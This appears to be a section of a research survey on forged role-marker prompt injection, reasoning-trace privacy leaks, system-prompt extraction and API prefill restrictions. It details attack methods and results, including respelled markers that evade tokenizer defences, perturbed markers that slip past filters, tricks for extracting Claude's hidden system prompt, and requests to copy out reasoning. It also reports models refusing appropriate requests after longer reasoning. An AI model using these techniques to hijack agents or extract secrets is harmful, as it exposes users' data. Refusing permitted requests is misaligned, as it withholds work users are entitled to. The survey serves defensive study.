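Zhan and colleagues ran open-weight models themselves and controlled how the tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) encoded role markers. A tokenizer can encode a twelve-character marker as one special token or as six ordinary tokens. Both decode to the same text, so a log of the conversation would look identical either way.

In their experiments, the attacker controlled one tool result, and an attack succeeded if the model's next step included a call to the attacker's tool. Splitting a marker also makes the sequence 7 to 33 tokens longer, which could affect the model by itself. The researchers therefore added a "matched" condition that kept the special tokens and split the same number of extra tokens out of ordinary words nearby. If ASR is the attack success rate, the value of the special tokens is

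$$\Delta = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{matched}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{split}}$$

The extra tokens alone made almost no difference, at most 1.7 percentage points in the main test. Real special tokens made a large one on three of the four model families. These are the success rates for 400 cases in which the planted instruction called a harmful tool:

| Model | Real special tokens | Same characters, split | Role names in plain words | Best respelling found by search |
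|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 72.6% |

The gap between Qwen and Llama also appeared when the researchers used a version of the forgery that ends in a fake assistant opening. Splitting the markers, so that the model no longer received the real tokens, lowered the attack's success rate by 18.8 points on Qwen3-8B, from 89.3% to 70.5%, and by 61.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B, from 99.0% to 37.5%.

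Qwen apparently recognises the marker from its spelling. When Zhan and colleagues capitalised the first letter of each split marker, success on Qwen fell by a further 39 points, while on Llama it rose by about three. Qwen also writes a block of reasoning before it acts, where it can work out that a new message seems to have begun. Switching this reasoning off cut success with split markers from 75.3% to 35.8% and widened the gap from about 8 points to 50. Both tests used the standard forgery, so they explain the 19 and the 61 only if the other version behaves the same way.

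Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-4.5 reasons too and still obeyed only 11.1% of the split forgeries. The spelling of its marker made a difference of only four points. Qwen's gap also varies with the forgery, from zero with one version to 18.8 points with another, so it isn't a fixed property of the model.

Splitting the markers into single characters reduced completed attacks by 54 percentage points in Zhan and colleagues' experiment, but an earlier experiment had found almost no effect. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the same split on Qwen3-8B, and the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues reproduced that tiny shift when they measured the same probability on their own data. The probability was too close to 100% to show the effect. The measurement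 also assumed that the model had already started a tool call, so it didn't test whether the model would start one.

### Why one token carries so much authority

A model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers it has learned for that token. Zhan and colleagues kept every token in its place and replaced only the vectors of the forged markers. On Llama, the attack scored 98.2% with the real marker's vector and 58.4% with the average of the vectors for the marker's split pieces. It scored 96.1% with the vector of a different special token and 98.4% with that of the nearest ordinary token, so the effect doesn't require a special token on this model.

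The likely reason is that developers train models on conversations in which the special tokens appear only where a message really begins or ends, so the models learn to treat those tokens' vectors as a signal that new instructions may follow. The researchers compared three models before and after this training, and all three preferred the real token to its split form only afterward.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) concludes instead that when a text's style and its role tags conflict, style dominates in the model's internal representation. Style can't be the only factor, since identical text produced gaps of 39 to 66 points on three model families. Edelman and colleagues asked models who had sent a given piece of text, in conversations with either misleading content or fake markers. Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely made mistakes with misleading content but failed on fake markers, while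 GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. The results changed with the wording of the question, so the ranking of models is less reliable than the finding that they use both content and markers.

### Encoding untrusted text safely

An operator who runs an open-weight model can prevent a message's content from producing special tokens, but this protection isn't automatic. Zhan and colleagues confirmed that vLLM, a common program for serving models, turned markers in user messages and tool results into real special tokens. Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option that splits these markers into ordinary tokens.

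The option covers only tokens that a model's configuration file declares special, and many files omit the markers around tool calls and tool results. The researchers checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face and found this gap in 255 of them. Forgeries that used the uncovered markers were weaker than forged system messages, but on all four models that had such markers, they still scored 9 to 20 points higher with real tokens than with split ones.

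They propose encoding trusted and untrusted text separately, with special tokens disabled for the untrusted part. This left every token unchanged in 545 ordinary tool results from AgentDojo. The agents completed 69.0% of their normal tasks with the defence and 64.9% without it. That difference is within the noise, though the test was too small to rule out a moderate loss. The separation has to happen in the tokenizer. If software splits a marker, turns the pieces back into text and then re-encodes the whole prompt, the special token reappears.

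The defence protects somewhat less than the main results suggest, because an attacker who expects splitting can write something other than the exact markers. On Llama and Seed-OSS, plain role names worked better than split markers. Zhan and colleagues also tried more than a hundred respellings per model against the defence and picked the best using a separate set of cases. The chosen respellings recovered most of the success that the attack had lost (last column of the table). On three models, the best respelling used ordinary tokens whose vectors were close to those of the real markers, which fits the result of the vector replacement.

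The encoding reliably removes real special tokens and stops the simplest forgery, but what an attacker can do with ordinary tokens depends on the model. In AgentDojo's complete tasks, where attacks are harder to complete, splitting reduced the attack success rate on Llama-3.1 in the banking scenarios from 22.5% to 6.7%. The search for respellings didn't cover AgentDojo.

### Stripping text that looks like a marker

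A filter could delete markers from tool results before the model reads them, but a filter that matches only exact markers is easy to evade. Chang and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the characters in the forged markers, and in AgentDojo the altered versions still succeeded more often than plain text on all three models they tried. The same kind of change worked less well for Zhan and colleagues. On Seed-OSS-36B, altered markers succeeded in 21.4% of cases, compared with 31.1% for plain role names.

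Changing a marker too much can also stop it from working. When Chang and colleagues replaced its letters with similar-looking characters from other alphabets, the attack success rate in AgentDojo fell from 54.8% to 17.5% on Qwen3 and from 51.4% to 0.3% on gpt-oss. The lower rates are exactly those for plain text, so the disguised markers added nothing. A filter therefore only has to catch imitations that the model still responds to, but the operator would have to find out which those are.

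Chang and colleagues also tested two detectors that scan tool results for injections. Both reduced the number of successful attacks. They caught forged conversations more often when the conversations contained role markers, apparently because the markers made the attack easier to recognize. But when a detector flagged a result, the agent lost the entire result, including the information the user had asked for, so it completed fewer tasks.

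### Recent models and forged conversations

Edelman and colleagues tested newer closed models, assuming that an attacker couldn't insert the models' special tokens. They say the models' tokenizers split any marker in a tool result, but outsiders can't verify this for a hosted service. The planted text imitated a conversation in which the assistant finished the user's first task and the user then asked for another.

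Models refuse some requests no matter who makes them. To allow for this, the researchers also had the real user ask for the attacker's task and compared the two rates. These are the results for AgentDojo's office scenarios:

| Model | Forged user asks | Real user asks | First rate as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
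| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |

Claude Opus 5 carried out fewer than a third of the tasks, but it did so about as often for the forger as for the user. The researchers attribute the figure above 100% to chance. In a simpler set of tasks that they built, the attack worked at least 98% of the time on five of six models and 72.5% of the time on the sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

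The attacker had more freedom here than in AgentDojo's normal setup, which changes certain characters when it writes out tool results. With that formatting, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Claude Opus 5. It worked on both with JSON, another common format. Claude's resistance depended on a formatting detail that an operator might choose for unrelated reasons.

These results don't contradict the finding that splitting markers helps. Nobody outside the companies can give these models the same forgery with real special tokens, so outsiders can't calculate $\Delta$ for them. Splitting may already block cruder attacks, even though a convincing conversation in ordinary tokens still gets through.

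### Training a model to use the real boundaries

In principle the model can identify the speaker, because a real special token precedes every true role name. Edelman and colleagues describe three rules that a model could learn for this task. It could use content, since short requests usually come from users and blocks of data from tools. It could use the latest text that resembles a marker, or it could use only real special tokens. All three rules give the same answer in ordinary conversations, so ordinary training does not favor the third.

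Training against attacks has the same weakness if the attacks are too similar. The researchers first showed this on a tiny two-layer network, in conversations where each speaker used a different mix of tokens. After basic training, the network identified speakers mainly by content. They then trained it on tool messages whose content looked like a user's. It learned to resist those, but it began to treat fake markers as real, though it had mostly ignored them before.

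The idea was also tested on Qwen3.5-27B, which at first misidentified the sender of the text in every attack. Training on misleading content raised its accuracy on new examples of that attack to 100%, but its accuracy stayed at 0% on imitations of Qwen's own markers and reached 36.2% on other fake markers. A second version, trained on fake markers, scored 100% on new fake markers and still 0% on misleading content.

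A developer could train one model on both kinds, but the researchers didn't, and they doubt that more examples would guarantee a sound rule. Their test also covers only how the model answers questions about the speaker, so the trained versions might still act on a forged instruction.

The researchers' own defence leaves the model unchanged. It compares the true role of each token, which the operator's software already records, with the role the model has assigned to it. Asking the model for the assigned role worked until the planted text told it to lie, after which Gemma 4 31B attributed everything to the tool. The researchers instead trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal values, to distinguish tool messages from other messages, using conversations made of random tokens. The probe raised an alarm when part of a tool result registered as something else. On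 two open-weight models, it caught over 99% of the successful forgeries, including those with the order to lie, and raised no false alarms in the test set.

The probe needs access to the network's internals, and it can't detect an injection in a tool's result that doesn't imitate another role. None of the test attacks came from a search for text that would fool the probe. The respellings that got around the tokenizer defence are a reason to run such a search before relying on the probe.

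### Evidence about disclosure itself

In InjecAgent's "data stealing" category, splitting the role markers lowered attack success from 99.5% to 49.1% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 92.3% to 27.2% on GLM-4.5. These rates don't directly measure leaks, because Zhan and colleagues counted a success when the model called the attacker's tool, without checking whether any private data reached the attacker.

AgentDojo comes closer, because it checks the outcome. One of its tasks is to forward a security code from the user's e-mail to an outside address, and success there discloses user data, though only in a simulation. The published rates combine such tasks with others that reveal nothing. The rates for Edelman and colleagues' own set also combine the two kinds, since its tasks include both forwarding documents and adjusting a thermostat.

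Deng and colleagues report testing 942 commercial agents and finding more than 70 vulnerabilities that the vendors confirmed. Their method forges an assistant reply and a user message and searches automatically for the most effective template. The consequences ranged from data theft to running the attacker's code on the victim's machine, so not every vulnerability was a leak, but forged markers have exposed data in commercial products.

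*An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) was designed to measure disclosure directly by trying to make a deployed chatbot send out fictitious personal information. Its technique imitates a pattern of earlier requests and answers and doesn't need special tokens. However, the attacker has to predict what the user will ask, which is easiest for routine requests such as summarising a page.

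None of these experiments measured how often forged markers succeed in extracting a system message. The nearest result comes from an older paper. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) used an optimiser to find strings that made Llama-2-7b-chat repeat system prompts it had been told to keep secret, including prompts not used in the search. One string also made the model address the system prompt to the attacker through an imaginary e-mail tool. Because the optimiser could choose any text that worked, the result doesn't isolate the effect of a forged role marker.

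## Leaks through scratchpads and reasoning traces

A model's scratchpad often repeats parts of the system message or the user's data, so it can leak a secret even when the answer does not contain that secret.

### Notes between hidden tags

In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a feature called Artifacts, which opened documents, code and web pages in a panel beside the chat. One user got Claude to reveal the system message behind the feature, piece by piece, and described the results in *The Claude Artifacts system prompt (or message)* and *Claude can't tell you what it's thinking*. According to the text he recovered, before each artifact Claude had to write a sentence, inside a pair of thinking tags, about whether the content warranted one. If it did, Claude wrote a second sentence there about whether the artifact was new or an update. The tags never appeared in the data sent to his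 browser, so he concluded that software on Anthropic's servers removed the notes.

Hiding by tag is simple in principle. The software reads the model's output as it arrives, stops passing it on at the opening tag and starts again after the closing tag. A simple filter of this kind would behave as follows:

| What the model writes | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| A note between the correct tags, then the answer | The answer |
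| A quotation from its instructions that includes the opening tag | Nothing after the tag |
| A note between altered tags, then the answer | The note and the answer |
| A note between the correct tags, more notes after them, then the answer | The later notes and the answer |

The user apparently ran into the second case. When he asked for the instructions about artifacts, the reply stopped where the instructions mentioned the tag, and the request ended in a network error. This happened again at another mention of the tag. He first suspected a guard on the system message, but he got the missing text by asking for it backwards, and then by asking Claude to write the tag without its brackets. The filter evidently looked for the exact tag. The chat interface also garbled the sample artifacts in the instructions, seemingly because it treated them as real artifacts.

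He recovered the instruction to write notes, but not the notes Claude wrote about his own artifacts. A user could expose those by getting Claude to write them between altered tags. He tried this, but reports only that it didn't produce the negative verdict he was looking for. He suspected that the software used each note to determine whether to create the artifact, but he couldn't think of a way to test this. When he told Claude to consider every artifact worthless, it still made them and filled them with sarcastic remarks about wasted bandwidth. The sarcasm may have come from the hidden notes or directly from his instruction. He also wasn't certain that he had the whole system message, and he found another section of it while editing his post.

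### Internal text in a progress panel

In 2026, a user of Claude's research feature came across internal text without asking for any. The feature shows a title for its subagents' work in a progress panel. The user had asked about the causes of the First World War, but one title ended with a few words about disabled warnings. The browser's developer tools showed that the full title was much too long for the panel and that the rest of it was about system updates on Windows and macOS.

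The user repeated the research request many times and got a long or irrelevant heading in about 5–10% of cases. Most of the extra text was broken formatting code, but it also included a request for Hebrew calligraphy lessons in Sydney and a set of instructions for writing short titles.

The calligraphy request looked like another customer's, so the user reported the problem. Anthropic replied that no private data had leaked and that the panel was displaying the subagents' internal context, which included the system prompt, the tool definitions and the user's own saved preferences. The odd requests were examples Anthropic had written for the system prompt and did not consider confidential.

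Telling the model to keep the system prompt secret would not have helped here, because the interface displayed the text. The same fault could have shown one customer's record to another customer if the record had been in the subagent's context. The evidence that this didn't happen is Anthropic's own statement, since an outsider can't tell an invented request from a real one.

### Personal data in the reasoning

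In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) measured how often reasoning models write down personal data they should keep private. The models acted as personal assistants with a user's details in their context, which is also where ChatGPT's memory profile is stored. The researchers generated 20 fictitious profiles, each with 26 fields such as age, address and current medication. In each case, the model was asked for one field in one of eight scenarios, such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment. Combining every profile, field and scenario gave 4,160 cases.

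Whether the model should answer depended on the scenario. A doctor's office may need the user's age, while a restaurant normally doesn't. The system message told the model to share only what the task required and to avoid unnecessary personal data in its reasoning, where it could write a placeholder instead. GPT-4o-mini then searched the reasoning and the answer for personal data.

Green and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models with between 8 billion and over 600 billion parameters. Eight of them were reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before they answer:

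| Model | Traces with personal data | Answers with data the model should have withheld |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 51.9% | 28% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 52.9% | 11% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 53.7% | 12% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 51.4% | 8% |
| s1-32B | 19.1% | 14% |
| s1.1-32B | 78.0% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | 54.6% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.5% | 5% |

The models almost never used the placeholders. DeepSeek-R1 used them most often, in 5.4% of its traces. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the first seems to count any personal field and the second only those that the scenario gave no reason to share. Even so, the amount of personal data in a model's traces was a poor predictor of how often its answers leaked such data. Among the six models with personal data in about half of their traces, answers leaked in 5% to 28% of cases.

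Reasoning usually made the assistants more useful, but its effect on the privacy of their answers was mixed. All four reasoning models based on Qwen 2.5 32B leaked more than the original model, which leaked in 5% of cases, but R1-Llama-8B leaked less than the Llama model it came from. In a second test, the models did tasks on simulated websites, including a shop and a discussion forum. Seven of the eight reasoning models leaked in fewer of these tasks than the models they came from.

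### What happens when a model reasons for longer

Green and colleagues also controlled how long three of the models reasoned. Whenever a model produced its end marker early, the software replaced the marker with a hesitant phrase, and the model kept reasoning. At the chosen limit, the software inserted a sentence that ended the reasoning. Both steps are prefills placed inside the reasoning.

When the limit rose from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share of traces with personal data increased by 12.35 percentage points on average, while leaks in the answers fell by 9.85 points. However, R1-Qwen-14B and R1-Llama-70B also refused more of the requests they should have answered, and their rates of appropriate sharing fell by 7.8 and 3.5 points. QwQ-32B showed no clear trend. The models seem to have become less likely to share any data in their answers, rather than better at distinguishing what they should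 share.

The experiment can't show that length alone made the models more cautious. Each extension began with words that cast doubt on the model's last conclusion, and Green and colleagues suggest that these words made the models reconsider. A model that reasons for longer because its task is harder might not become more cautious.

### Records that appear only in the reasoning

In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) studied whether models protect other people's records. The main subject was Apertus v1.5, an open Swiss model that public bodies can run themselves. The experiment also covered five other model families, three of which can reason before they answer.

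Each system message described a service, such as a hospital's patient portal, and contained three synthetic records, one belonging to the logged-in user and two to other people. A rule forbade the model from giving the user anyone else's data, even in part, in translation or as a summary. Each of the 90 scenarios had seven requests. One asked for the data directly, three offered a false value and asked for a correction, and three asked for a translation, summary or export.

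A *hidden leak* means that a protected identifier, such as a social security number or a diagnosis, appears in the reasoning but not in the answer. *Exposure* means that one appears in either place. These are the results with reasoning switched on, for replies in which the model finished reasoning within the token limit:

| Model | Leak in the answer | Hidden leak | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 79% | 7% | 87% |
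| Apertus 70B | 51% | 20% | 73% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 27% | 50% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 75% | 13% | 89% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0% | 49% | 50% |

Reasoning lowered the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked protected data from 55% to 42%, but leaks in its reasoning traces brought total exposure to 65%. With Apertus 8B, reasoning raised answer leaks from 69% to 79%, and total exposure reached 87%.

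Models can have low rates of hidden leaks for opposite reasons. Gemma 4 31B rarely wrote down the protected records at all, while Apertus 8B usually put them in its answer, where a leak doesn't count as hidden.

Otroshi Shahreza then added an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning, but it did not significantly reduce hidden leaks on any of the seven models tested. On Qwen3 8B, the rate went from 22% to 23%. The only significant change was an increase from 13% to 17% on Olmo 3 7B Think. Olmo's traces may not have contained more data, though, because a leak also becomes hidden when the model removes the data from its answer and leaves it in the reasoning.

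The system message was the only protection in this study. In a real hospital portal, access controls could keep the other patients' records out of the model's context.

### Why a model writes down what it should withhold

A model deciding whether to disclose something often restates it first. Green and colleagues examined 100 traces that contained private data and found that the model had recalled a single fact about the user in 74.8% of them and several facts in another 16.5%. In a typical trace, the model noted that somebody wanted the user's age and then stated the age. The profile was in the context, so the model only had to copy the number. In the user-gender experiment, by contrast, the hidden fact was in the model's parameters.

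Some tasks are hard to do without using private data in the reasoning. To say whether a social security number is correct, the model has to compare it with the one on record. For most of the models Otroshi Shahreza tested with reasoning on, when an attacker offered a false value and the answer revealed the true one, the model had compared the two in at least 98% of the reasoning traces. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), when a user asks a programming agent to remove private data from a session, the model rereads the history and lists in its reasoning the values it has to remove.

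But a model can tell from the name of the field alone that a restaurant has no good reason to ask for the user's age, without knowing that she is 34. Needing the data also can't explain why Olmo 3 7B Think reproduced other people's records in 32% of its replies to a question about a form's deadline. The other six models in that test did so in at most 7% of theirs.

Another explanation is that models haven't learned to follow instructions while they reason. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, note that developers usually train reasoning models without aligning the reasoning itself. They tested six small models on instructions unrelated to privacy, and Qwen3 14B followed 90% of them in its answers but only 38% in its reasoning. A request for placeholders would fail for the same reason as a request for a particular format.

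### How a secret gets from the trace to a person

A secret in a reasoning trace harms nobody until someone else learns it. For leaks that pass through the trace,

$$P(\text{disclosure}) = P(\text{secret in trace}) \times P(\text{reaches an outsider} \mid \text{secret in trace})$$

Most of the percentages so far concern the first factor. The second depends largely on the product. It is close to 1 if the interface shows the reasoning to the user, and can be very low if the software deletes the reasoning at once and none of it appears in the answer.

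*Stored traces.* A company may store reasoning traces that its customers never see, so *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) counts anyone who later gains access to logs, for example through monitoring or debugging tools, as a possible attacker. Users also publish their sessions with programming agents, sometimes with the reasoning included in encoded form. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reconstructed such reasoning on a large scale and found 704 pieces of sensitive information in sessions from real users. The recovered secrets included 62 different API keys, which work like passwords. Of the 704 pieces, 640 also appeared in the visible chat, so users had already disclosed them by posting the sessions. The other 64 appeared only in the reasoning.

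A model can start reasoning again in its answer, and hiding the text inside the reasoning tags doesn't remove this because it comes after the closing tag. In one of Green and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 correctly used a placeholder in its reasoning and refused to give the user's age, but then began reasoning again in the answer and stated that the user was 41. The researchers found signs of reasoning in 5.55% of answers on average, and in 26.4% for s1-32B. They searched for phrases that often open a trace, such as "Okay", so these figures may include some ordinary answers.

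Some answers leak because the model repeats its reasoning in them, but this accounted for only 9.4% of the 100 leaking answers that the researchers examined. In 39.8%, the model had misjudged what the situation called for. For example, it might tell an employer how often the user exercises because the job could be physically demanding.

*Injected requests.* A model's reasoning is already in its context when it starts its answer, so an attacker can ask the model to repeat it. Green and colleagues ended the prompt with an instruction to copy out any text in the context that began the way reasoning usually does. For comparison, they ran a second attack that asked for the system prompt, which contained the user's profile. In 24.7% of cases on average, the extracted reasoning contained at least one private field that the extracted prompt lacked. The figure was 49.5% for s1.1-32B.

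The 24.7% measures how often attacking the reasoning extracted something that attacking the prompt had missed, not the share of all traces extracted. The actual prompt always contained the full profile, so if a model had copied it perfectly, attacking the reasoning would have added nothing. The result therefore depends partly on how well the models resisted the request for the prompt.

*Later turns.* Some products leave the reasoning in the conversation history. To test the effect, Otroshi Shahreza removed the other people's records from the system message after the first reply, so that the target's record remained only in the earlier reasoning. A second message then asked the model what it had found. These are the results for conversations in which the first answer had withheld the record:

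| Model | Record in the first trace | Record in the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 22 of 61 | 2 of 22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 107 of 120 | 2 of 107 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 57 of 61 | 8 of 57 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 138 of 175 | 0 of 138 |

The two factors can differ widely. The larger of the two Olmo models wrote the record into 79% of these first traces but never disclosed it in the next answer in 138 attempts, so its true disclosure rate is probably below about 2%. The smaller one disclosed the record in 14% of the conversations where it could. These figures cover only one way of asking, and a more persistent attacker might do better. A provider can encrypt the stored reasoning, but encryption didn't fully protect Claude's reasoning before Anthropic restricted edits to the surrounding conversation.

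*Refusals.* A model can also pass on what it has looked up without writing an identifier in its answer. Otroshi Shahreza had users ask whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis on file. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of the people who had a psychiatric diagnosis, but for only 25% of those who didn't. Most of the others without one got a plain "no". Suppose that half of the people in a group have such a diagnosis. If the model refuses to answer about one of them, the probability that this person has it is

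$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.5}{0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.5} = 0.75$$

Qwen3 32B had checked the diagnosis in its reasoning before deciding to refuse, so the refusal revealed something about the diagnosis. A filter that looks for names and numbers would not prevent this leak, and neither would hiding the trace completely.

### Keeping the data out of the reasoning

Green and colleagues tested a method called RANA, in which GPT-4o-mini replaces every piece of personal data in a model's finished reasoning with a placeholder, and the model then writes its answer from the edited version. Across the eight reasoning models, leaks in the answers fell by 3.13 percentage points on average, while the share of appropriate requests that the models answered fell by 8.13 points.

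RANA had no effect on the privacy of DeepSeek-R1's or QwQ-32B's answers. To find out why, the researchers changed a detail in the reasoning, for example from "female" to "woman", and checked which version appeared in the answer. Most models' answers tended to use the prompt's original wording, and this tendency was strongest in these two. Both models drew on the profile in the prompt again when generating their answers, so censoring the reasoning made little difference. The edited trace would still be safer to store in a log than the unedited one, but the answer scores don't measure that benefit.

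Puerto and colleagues instead trained models to follow instructions while reasoning. They used maths problems with added instructions about the form of the reasoning, such as writing it as a bulleted plan or in the voice of Albert Einstein. None of the examples concerned privacy. Training the models to follow instructions in their reasoning made them worse at following instructions in their answers, so the researchers prepared two small sets of parameter changes. The software uses one during the reasoning and switches to the other before the answer.

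In one of their tests, the system message contained confidential information protected by a password. It prohibited the model from writing the password anywhere and from writing the confidential information in its reasoning. Before the training, Qwen3 14B kept the password out of 99.9% of its answers, but its privacy score for the reasoning was only 11.8%. After the training, the scores were 99.2% and 90.0%. The untrained model received the same instruction and one worked example, so the improvement came from the training. This supports the view that models leak in their reasoning partly because they haven't learned to obey instructions there.

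The training made all six models worse at maths, with accuracy falling by 14 to 19 percentage points. Qwen3 14B's accuracy fell from 45% to 28%. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, also leaked more on the password test than before the training. Puerto and colleagues think that their small training set may be partly responsible and that developers could reduce the loss by including such examples in a model's full training.

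They compared their method with a version of RANA that was given every secret in advance and so deleted all of them from the reasoning. On the password test with Qwen3 14B, this version scored 100% for privacy, but the share of cases in which the model gave the confidential information to users with the correct password fell from 73% to 65%. With the training, that share was 83%, so the training did not always make a model less useful, although it lowered the share from 78% to 62% on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

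Another approach, *SALT* (2025), changes the model's internal activations as it reasons to make leaks less likely without retraining. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (2026) notes that this requires access to the model's internal states and a careful choice of what to change. A company that rents a closed model through an API normally can't access those states or retrain the model to prevent leaks, but it can still decide who reads the logs it keeps.

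## API changes that stop callers from writing the model's turn

A provider that hosts a model can reject requests in which the caller has written the start of the model's reply. Anthropic began doing this with Claude in February 2026, although it had long recommended prefill to developers. The rule blocks the most direct way to prefill newer Claude models, but callers can still write the model's earlier replies in a conversation. It also doesn't apply to models that people run on their own computers.

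### Anthropic removes prefill from Claude

Anthropic's older guide called prefill a powerful technique and said that a few prefilled sentences could vastly improve Claude's performance in some cases. In its code example, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour and the prefill already says green, so Claude only has to supply the reason. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) show that the company was still extending the feature in January 2025, when it began to allow prefills in requests that use tools.

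Anthropic's API began rejecting prefills with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. A request to that model that ends with an assistant message gets a 400 error, the standard web code for a faulty request. The entry for that day mentions the change in one sentence and gives no reason. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, return the same error, and in October Anthropic warned developers that prefills can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5 too. Anthropic is also retiring the older models that accept prefills. It scheduled Claude Opus 4.1 for retirement in August 2026 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 30 November.

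### What replaced prefill, and what broke

For programs that need JSON, Anthropic suggests structured outputs. The developer sends a schema, which lists the fields a reply must contain and the type of each value, and the API guarantees that the reply fits it. Software usually enforces a schema by ruling out, at each step, every token that would break it. A schema is more reliable than a prefilled brace because it constrains the whole reply, not just the first character. Anthropic had offered structured outputs as a trial since November 2025 and made them generally available for the Claude 4.5 models a week before it released Opus 4.6. To control style, Anthropic suggests instructions in the system prompt, which the model isn't guaranteed to follow.

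A schema still lets the caller choose some of the words in the reply, because the caller names the fields. A model that has to fill in a field may also be less able to refuse than one that writes freely. The experiments that used prefills to extract hidden facts didn't test this, so it's unclear whether a schema could have some of the same effect.

The change also broke programs whose developers may never have meant to use prefill. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), from the agent framework Agno, reports that conversations ending with an assistant message had caused silent failures or malformed requests. In the thread *Discourse AI*, on the support forum of the discussion software maker Discourse, a user asked why a bot that had worked with Claude 4.5 returned the new error with Claude 4.6. In June 2026, a user of Google's programming tool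 Antigravity complained in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* that, by their own estimate, over 70% of requests failed this way. The user didn't know whether Anthropic or Google had changed something.

Agno automatically adds a user message whenever a conversation would end with an assistant message and the model doesn't accept prefills. The request then goes through, but the assistant's last message becomes a finished turn, so a program that expected Claude to continue a half-written sentence would get a new reply instead.

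### What callers can still write

Anthropic's rule, as worded in the error message, requires the last message to come from the user but doesn't restrict earlier messages. A caller can therefore invent an earlier reply from the model and add a question after it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, which rejects prefills, with transcripts whose assistant turns another model had written.

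In Li, Phuong and Tan's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, an invented earlier admission revealed less than a true prefill but still worked fairly well. Anthropic's rule would have blocked only the prefill.

The rule partly protects a product that carelessly forwards assistant messages from a user's browser, because a request that ends with an assistant message now fails. But if the product uses a framework that adds a user message after it, as Agno does, the fake assistant message can still reach Claude as an earlier reply.

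In November 2026, Anthropic began a trial of message threads, which keep the conversation on its servers so that callers send only the new messages. A service that accepted only new user messages could stop callers from inventing earlier replies from the model. However, message threads are optional, and Anthropic offers them to make requests smaller and replies faster.

### Other vendors and open-weight models

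OpenAI's interface didn't accept prefilled replies when Li, Phuong and Tan tested GPT-4.1, but DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud have documented prefill features. Wang and colleagues found 22 models on OpenRouter that accepted prefills.

The provider's server enforces API rules outside the neural network, so they can't protect an open-weight model that someone runs with their own software. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *INSEP* that a hosted service can also filter inputs, limit the number of requests, monitor use and withdraw access, while an attacker with the weights can keep trying offline for as long as they like.

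This matters less for system messages than for information a developer has trained a model to withhold, such as the facts that censored models leave out. The person who runs an open-weight model usually wrote its system message, so they don't need to extract it. A company that runs an open-weight model for its customers controls the server, so it can reject final assistant messages as Anthropic does.

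### Preserved thinking

Since September 2026, Anthropic's API has also rejected requests to some models if the system prompt, tools or messages before an encrypted reasoning block have changed since Claude produced the block.

On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the check applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check covers every account.

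Anthropic says it aims to make distillation, the training of one model on another's output, harder. It describes campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts to collect Claude's reasoning without permission. These campaigns commonly edited the earlier conversation to make Claude print its reasoning.

The check also affects ordinary programs that summarise the early turns of a long conversation, or that insert reminders or change the available tools partway through. A developer can ask the API to drop the affected reasoning blocks instead of returning an error, but Claude then continues without its earlier reasoning and may use many more tokens. Anthropic recommends this option only as a temporary measure.

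The check may also protect confidential text that Claude repeats in its reasoning, though this is an inference. Previously, someone who obtained an encrypted block without the system message that produced it could put their own instructions in front of it. Now they would need the original system message. The check does not protect secrets that Claude repeats in its answers, and older accounts are still exempt from it on four models.

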